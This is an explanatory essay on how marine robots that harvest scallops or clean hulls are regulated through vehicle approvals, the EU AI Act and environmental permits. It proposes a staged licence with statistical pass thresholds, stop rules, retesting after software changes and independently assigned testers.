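Before TauTech could fish for scallops with its suction machine, Norway's fisheries directorate made the company show how the machine affected the seabed. Most makers of marine robots never have to do this. Governments regulate these machines partly through vehicle approvals, which cover whether a machine stays afloat, avoids collisions and remains under control. They also issue environmental permits, which cover an activity at a site, such as harvesting a shellfish bed. Marine engineers usually handle the approvals and biologists the permits. As a result, nobody may be responsible for checking that a robot can still tell a scallop from a starfish after its software changes.

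### Vehicle approval

The most detailed rules are in the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. The code applies to cargo ships, and Türk Loydu, a Turkish organisation that certifies ships, gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. The 24-metre V180 would be far too small. The IMO invited governments to apply the code to smaller ships "as far as practicable". The code covers only surface ships, so it does not apply to AUVs and ROVs.

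A ship's risk assessment under the code must include threats to the environment. The designers must also plan a "fallback state", which the ship enters if it can no longer stay within its operating limits and which should avoid harm to the marine environment. Both requirements would suit a harvesting robot. But the overall standard is the protection expected of a conventional ship. That is a fair test for oil leaks and groundings, but it doesn't help assess the effects of picking animals off the seabed.

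Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, asks whether pollution by an autonomous ship would legally count as pollution, since the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as something humans introduce. The definition includes what they introduce "indirectly", so oil from a robot that people built and launched would probably count. A more serious gap is that the definition covers only substances and energy, which excludes physical damage such as a robot crushing a sponge.

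Classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for ships and certify compliance, cover underwater robots. Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017), a preliminary release, applies to uncrewed vehicles on or below the surface, except remotely operated vehicles tethered to a ship. Engineers consider how each system's failure could affect people, nearby objects, the environment and the vehicle's work. They rate each system's importance as high, medium or low, and the highest rating determines how thoroughly an independent verifier checks it.

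This method would probably cover in detail a thruster fault that could drive an AUV into a reef. However, the code excludes risks from "mission specific equipment", which would include a gripper, a suction pump or a cleaning brush. The exclusion is understandable, because the society cannot assess every tool a customer might attach, but it leaves out the parts of a working robot most likely to hurt marine life. The owner must also state the vehicle's "environmental limitations", but this term refers to the sea conditions the vehicle can withstand and sets no limits on the harm it may cause.

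Other classification societies have their own rules. DNV's *Unmanned underwater vehicles* describes certification for both AUVs and ROVs. Marine Technology News' *ClassNK Offers Guidelines for ROV/AUVs* (2021) describes performance and safety guidelines that the Japanese society wrote when no international standard existed. Certification is generally voluntary for a small robot unless a customer or insurer requires it.

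Britain's *Workboat Code 3*, in force since December 2023, covers small commercial vessels, including remotely operated ones with nobody aboard. It excludes any vessel that does none of its work on the surface, so it does not cover an ROV but may cover the USV that carries it. An AUV that surfaces to send data is harder to classify. The code's section on pollution deals with oil, sewage, rubbish, exhaust and hull paint, but the code has no section on bycatch or stirred-up mud.

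The smallest British craft face lighter rules. Under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1 Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* (2026), a remotely operated craft between 2.5 and 4.5 metres long needs no certificate if its owner signs a declaration. The owner must list the hazards and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable, but no biologist has to see the list. A person must supervise the craft constantly, and it must not be capable of more than 6 knots. The agency can stop a craft that presents a serious risk to the environment, but only if somebody notices the risk.

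### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates software directly, and its stated aims include environmental protection. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to "serious harm to property or the environment". If a robot malfunctioned and injected hundreds of corals by mistake, that could plausibly meet the definition.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and most software for recognising marine animals probably does not qualify. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that serves a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that stops a robot's arm from hitting a diver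 could therefore qualify, but software that stops it from grabbing a wild starfish probably would not.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the required risk management will focus on health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Act will cover environmental harm more clearly in its incident reports than in the checks meant to prevent incidents.

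### Environmental permits

An environmental impact assessment predicts a project's effects before the authorities decide whether to allow it. In the United States, federal agencies must prepare a full statement for major actions that would significantly affect the environment. A shorter assessment can conclude that no full statement is necessary, as NOAA's assessment of its survey fleet did. The need for a full statement therefore depends largely on what officials consider significant, and a company testing one small robot may never reach that threshold.

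European law is much stricter inside protected nature sites. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Dutch authorities could license mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea only if no reasonable scientific doubt remained that the site would be undamaged. It also ruled that each annual licence could count as a new project, even though fishers had worked there for years. A shellfish robot in such a site would face a test at least as strict, but it might face no comparable test on ordinary seabed outside the site.

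The high seas treaty, formally the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, entered into force on 17 January 2026, as Friedman notes. National laws could usefully copy its threshold for environmental assessment. A government must screen an activity that may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the marine environment, or whose effects are unknown or poorly understood. If the screening gives reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes, the activity needs a full assessment. Most harvesting robots would need screening under this rule because so little is known about their effects.

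However, the treaty covers waters beyond national jurisdiction, which usually begin 200 nautical miles from shore. Almost all scallop beds, oyster farms and harbours are much closer. The treaty could matter for a robot working on a spill in mid-ocean, or for one near the boundary if its effects spread across it.

Wildlife permits protect particular animals wherever they are. American law forbids harassing marine mammals, which includes potentially disturbing their feeding or breeding. The government can authorise a company to disturb small numbers unintentionally for up to a year, if the effect on the population is negligible and the company monitors and reports it. This is close to a good model for licensing robots, because the permission is temporary and the company has to collect data, but it covers only marine mammals such as seals and whales, and not animals such as sponges or brittle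 stars.

Hull-cleaning companies usually need the port's permission, even if their vessel has national approval. *Workboat Code 3* notes that operators must still follow harbour bylaws. A port can forbid cleaning, approve each job or license a company, and it can ask for ISO 20679 test results. A robot that serves ships in ten ports may therefore need ten decisions. Ports with similar water and similar limits could accept each other's test reports, as long as they check the type and age of the paint.

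Different authorities can therefore demand most kinds of evidence, but none of them normally demands all of it:

| Question | Who can usually ask it | What may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Could the robot hit a ship or run out of control? | Maritime authorities and classification societies | Robots that work only underwater, if they have no voluntary certificate |
| Will it damage a protected site? | Conservation authorities | Damage to ordinary seabed |
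| Will it disturb seals or whales? | Wildlife agencies | Disturbance of most other animals |
| How much bycatch does it take? | Fisheries authorities | Animals killed during inspection or spill response |
| Does it release copper or live growth? | Ports | Growth that an inspection robot knocks off by accident |
| Is the new software as safe as the old? | Maritime authorities, for ships they certify | Changes to the software that chooses what to pick |

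### Building a staged licence

One authority could close many of these gaps by licensing a robot in stages and asking the other authorities to contribute conditions. Much of the process needed for this already exists in the IMO code, which has five steps: early design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. During testing, a ship can work under a provisional certificate limited to a stated area and period. Its individual systems must have passed their own tests first, and extra safeguards should be in place during the trial.

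The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Autonomy (MASS)* also describes a six-month pilot scheme in Britain that lets developers apply to test prototype vessels in parts of Plymouth Harbour. Mather (2026), a transport minister, told Parliament in *Unmanned Marine Systems* that the government would use evidence from trials and new certification routes when it legislates, but gave no date. Such trials could also produce ecological evidence if biologists surveyed the areas before and after each test.

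Certification rules must specify which country is responsible. The IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* records uncertainty about whether provisional certificates should come from the flag state, where the ship is registered, or the coastal state, whose waters it uses. The final code assigns the task to the ship's "Administration", which in IMO treaties means the flag state. That is workable for judging a ship's steering, but for a harvesting robot the coastal state should decide, because the damage would be to its seabed.

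The scallop robot from the assurance case can serve as an example. Its invented limits were 2 deaths of non-target animals per 1,000 picks and 1 millimetre of settled mud in a season anywhere more than 5 metres from its path. A staged licence might look like this:

| Stage | Scale | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Bench and tank tests | One robot and no wild animals | Recognition tests on images from an unfamiliar lease, 3,000 tank picks without crushing a neighbour, and measured braking with a full load |
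| Controlled trial | One robot on a small plot | At most 12 wrong choices in 1,000 proposed picks, then at most 9 deaths in 4,000 real picks |
| Limited licence | Five robots on one lease for at least a year | At most 74 deaths in 45,000 picks, mud below its limit, and a passed equivalence test on seabed animals |
| Expansion | 15 robots, then 50 | Every limit holds at each step, including a ceiling on total deaths |

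In the controlled trial, the robot is on a cable, and at first a person approves each pick. The software proposes 1,000 picks, and the observers record every wrong one before rejecting it. Twelve or fewer mistakes would be good evidence that the error rate is below the required limit of 1 in 50. Software that makes 1 mistake in 100 picks would have about a 79 per cent chance of passing.

The robot then makes 4,000 picks without approval while people watch and count the deaths. If deaths are independent and the true rate is r per pick, the chance of at most c deaths in n picks is

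P = Σ e^(−nr) (nr)^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to c

A robot that killed 4 animals per 1,000 picks, twice the limit, would kill an average of 16 in a trial of 4,000 picks. It would have about a 4 per cent chance of passing by killing 9 or fewer. A robot that killed 1.5 per 1,000, the rate in the earlier fault tree, would pass 92 per cent of the time. The trial would take about 15 working days at the pace of the Dalian contest.

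This trial rules out a robot with twice the permitted death rate, but does not prove that the robot meets the limit. Proving that in 4,000 picks would require 3 deaths or fewer, and the robot with a rate of 1.5 would have only a 15 per cent chance of passing. Leaving that proof to the limited licence is fairer, because five robots could make 45,000 picks in about 33 days, and the same robot would then have an 80 per cent chance of passing. The death count should include animals that die later in holding tanks.

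The seabed survey, a before-after-control-impact study, takes longer because biologists repeat their counts after a season and again a year later. If the limit is 20 per cent and samples vary as much as in the earlier examples, the biologists would need about 214 independent samples in each of the four sets used for a comparison, or 856 in all, to give robots that have no effect an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the robots are replacing a dredge, the biologists should also sample a dredged plot.

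As a robot fleet expands, it needs a limit on total deaths as well as on the death rate. Under a limit of 2 deaths per 1,000 picks, five robots working 200 days a year could kill 544 animals annually, and fifty could kill 5,440. The control site should stay unworked throughout the expansion. Norway granted its scallop quota without any published study of a stage between the Balsfjord trial and commercial-scale fishing.

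### Stop rules

Before the first dive, the authority and the operator should agree on what will halt the work, while neither knows which side the rule will disadvantage.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Six deaths in a block of 1,000 picks | Every robot with the same software stops | The operator finds the cause and repeats the controlled trial |
| A robot takes a protected animal | Every robot with the same software stops | The robot passes tests with realistic models of that animal |
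| Mud exceeds its limit | The robots leave that area | New measurements show that a lower speed or current limit works |
| Video or survey data go missing | The robots stay ashore after their current dive | Recording works again, and an outsider checks the unrecorded ground |

The rule on missing data removes a temptation. Without it, an operator having a bad week would benefit from a broken camera.

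The first rule catches large failures quickly and rarely interrupts good work. According to the fault tree, the robots would kill 6 animals per 1,000 picks if their second check stopped working in cloudy water. The rule would then have a 55 per cent chance of stopping the fleet in any one block and a 91 per cent chance of stopping it within three. Five robots would complete three blocks in just over two days. A fleet killing 1.5 animals per 1,000 picks would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one needless stop in 45,000 picks. Raising the trigger would reduce these interruptions but let a faulty fleet work for longer.

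With a large fleet, how quickly reviewers count matters more than the exact trigger. Fifty robots make 1,000 picks in about 35 minutes. If reviewers take a working day to check the video, the fleet could make another 13,600 picks and, at the faulty rate, kill about 82 more animals before anyone ordered a stop. The operator would need enough reviewers to keep up, or software that flags doubtful picks for them to check first.

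An AUV out of acoustic range cannot receive an order to stop, so each dive could require a new authorisation code that expires after a few hours. If the authority withheld the next code, the robots would finish their current dives and stay at the surface or ashore. The run-time monitor would still have to handle emergencies during a dive.

### Retesting after a change

Under the IMO code, a ship should have an additional survey after major modifications, including updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of its software. A retrained recognition program could be stable and still cause a harvesting robot to take more starfish. The robot should therefore have an additional survey after any change that could alter what it touches, how hard it pushes or when it stops.

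Some changes require repeating only part of the sequence, and a new format for mission logs requires none of it. New recognition software should pass the hidden test images, run for a while on working robots without controlling them, and then go through the controlled trial on one robot. A new gripper should go back to tank tests first. Putting a stronger pump on a suction machine would also change its sediment cloud, so the mud measurements would have to start again.

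A company that updates its software every week could not complete a 15-day trial for each update, but it could combine them into one or two releases a year. It could release urgent repairs without waiting for the next trial if they only make the robot stop sooner or reject more picks, although someone should still check that the robot doesn't stop by settling on the seabed. Under a similar provision in the EU AI Act, changes to high-risk systems that keep learning do not trigger a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the original one.

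### Who pays and who chooses the tester

The operator should normally pay for testing, because it profits from the robot. But if it also chooses the tester, the tester may fear losing future work after a bad report. This conflict of interest affects much of the existing evidence. TauTech commissioned the scallop trial at Balsfjord, Probotic helped pay for the test of its net-cleaning robot, and classification societies generally earn their fees from the companies whose equipment they certify. The results may still be correct. Lloyd's Register requires independent verification, but a verifier outside the design team can still rely on the customer for work.

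An experiment in Gujarat, India, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) suggests a way to make environmental testing more truthful. Factories there usually hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. A marine authority could likewise charge operators a testing fee and assign a qualified tester itself.

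The failed hull-cleaning study of 2024 suggests that there may be too few qualified testers to assign them at random. The authority could instead keep a short list of competent teams and send some of the samples to a second laboratory. The contract should guarantee payment for the work, including repeat analyses, whatever the result.

Cost is a serious problem for small firms. If each of the 856 seabed samples cost £100 to collect and sort, the survey would cost £85,600. That is about £1,700 per robot for a fleet of fifty, but more than £17,000 per robot for a start-up with five. Waiving the survey for small firms would be wrong, because their robots are as capable of crushing sponges as those of large firms.

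One company should not have to bear the whole cost. A government could pay for baseline counts and control sites, which would help it manage the bay even if no robots were ever used there. Several firms could test their machines on neighbouring plots and share one control site. A company that relied on an earlier company's survey could repay part of the survey's cost. The Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade body, wants a national facility for autonomous vessels that combines physical test ranges, simulation and environmental data. Such a facility could also provide tanks and trained biologists for firms that cannot afford their own.

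### Access to the data

Ships under the IMO code should store operating data for at least 30 days and give it to the authorities on request. That may be long enough for investigating a collision, but it is too short for ecological damage, which biologists might find months after a robot has left. A harvesting licence should require the operator to keep the robot's positions, software versions and video samples until the last follow-up survey, and preferably for several years afterwards.

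Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed map of a dense scallop bed would help competitors and poachers, and the video may reveal how the gripper works. The authority and its testers need the full records, but the operator could publish only the bycatch, hours worked, area covered, stops and survey results for each site, then release exact positions after a delay. The licence should state before the work starts that the operator cannot withhold a bad result as a trade secret.

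### Whether strict rules protect harmful methods

A demanding licence could keep a less harmful robot ashore while a dredge continues to dig up the same seabed. Something similar happened when pulse trawling was banned and Dutch boats went back to dragging chains. Delegates at the IMO had this concern too, and the IMO committee's report records the view that the code should not create unintended barriers while technology and experience are still developing.

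Delaying a release can do a lot of harm. Suppose a dredge kills 100 other animals for every 1,000 scallops it takes, and a robot kills 2. Five robots could take about 272,000 scallops in a 200-day year. If a dredge takes those scallops instead, it kills about 26,700 more animals each year than the robots would. With figures like these, waiting five years for perfect evidence would do far more damage than a trial of a robot that still has flaws.

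Staging answers much of this objection because the robots can start replacing the dredge under the limited licence. This could happen within a few months where baseline counts already exist. The authority can also hold the first trials on seabed that is already dredged. A robot that performs poorly would probably add little to the damage there, while one that performs well would reduce it soonest. Permission to work on undisturbed seabed would need separate evidence.

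But the argument about dredges holds only if robots replace them. A company could win a licence by promising to retire dredges, then run both on the same bed. The licence should therefore tie the number of robots to a matching cut in dredging. Dredge boats should also carry cameras and report their bycatch, which would set a measured standard for the robots to beat.

The authority also needs a deadline, or established fishers could block a competitor by asking for more studies. If the operator has met every condition and the authority has not replied within 60 days, the robots could keep working at their present scale. They could not expand until the authority gave its reasons or its consent.
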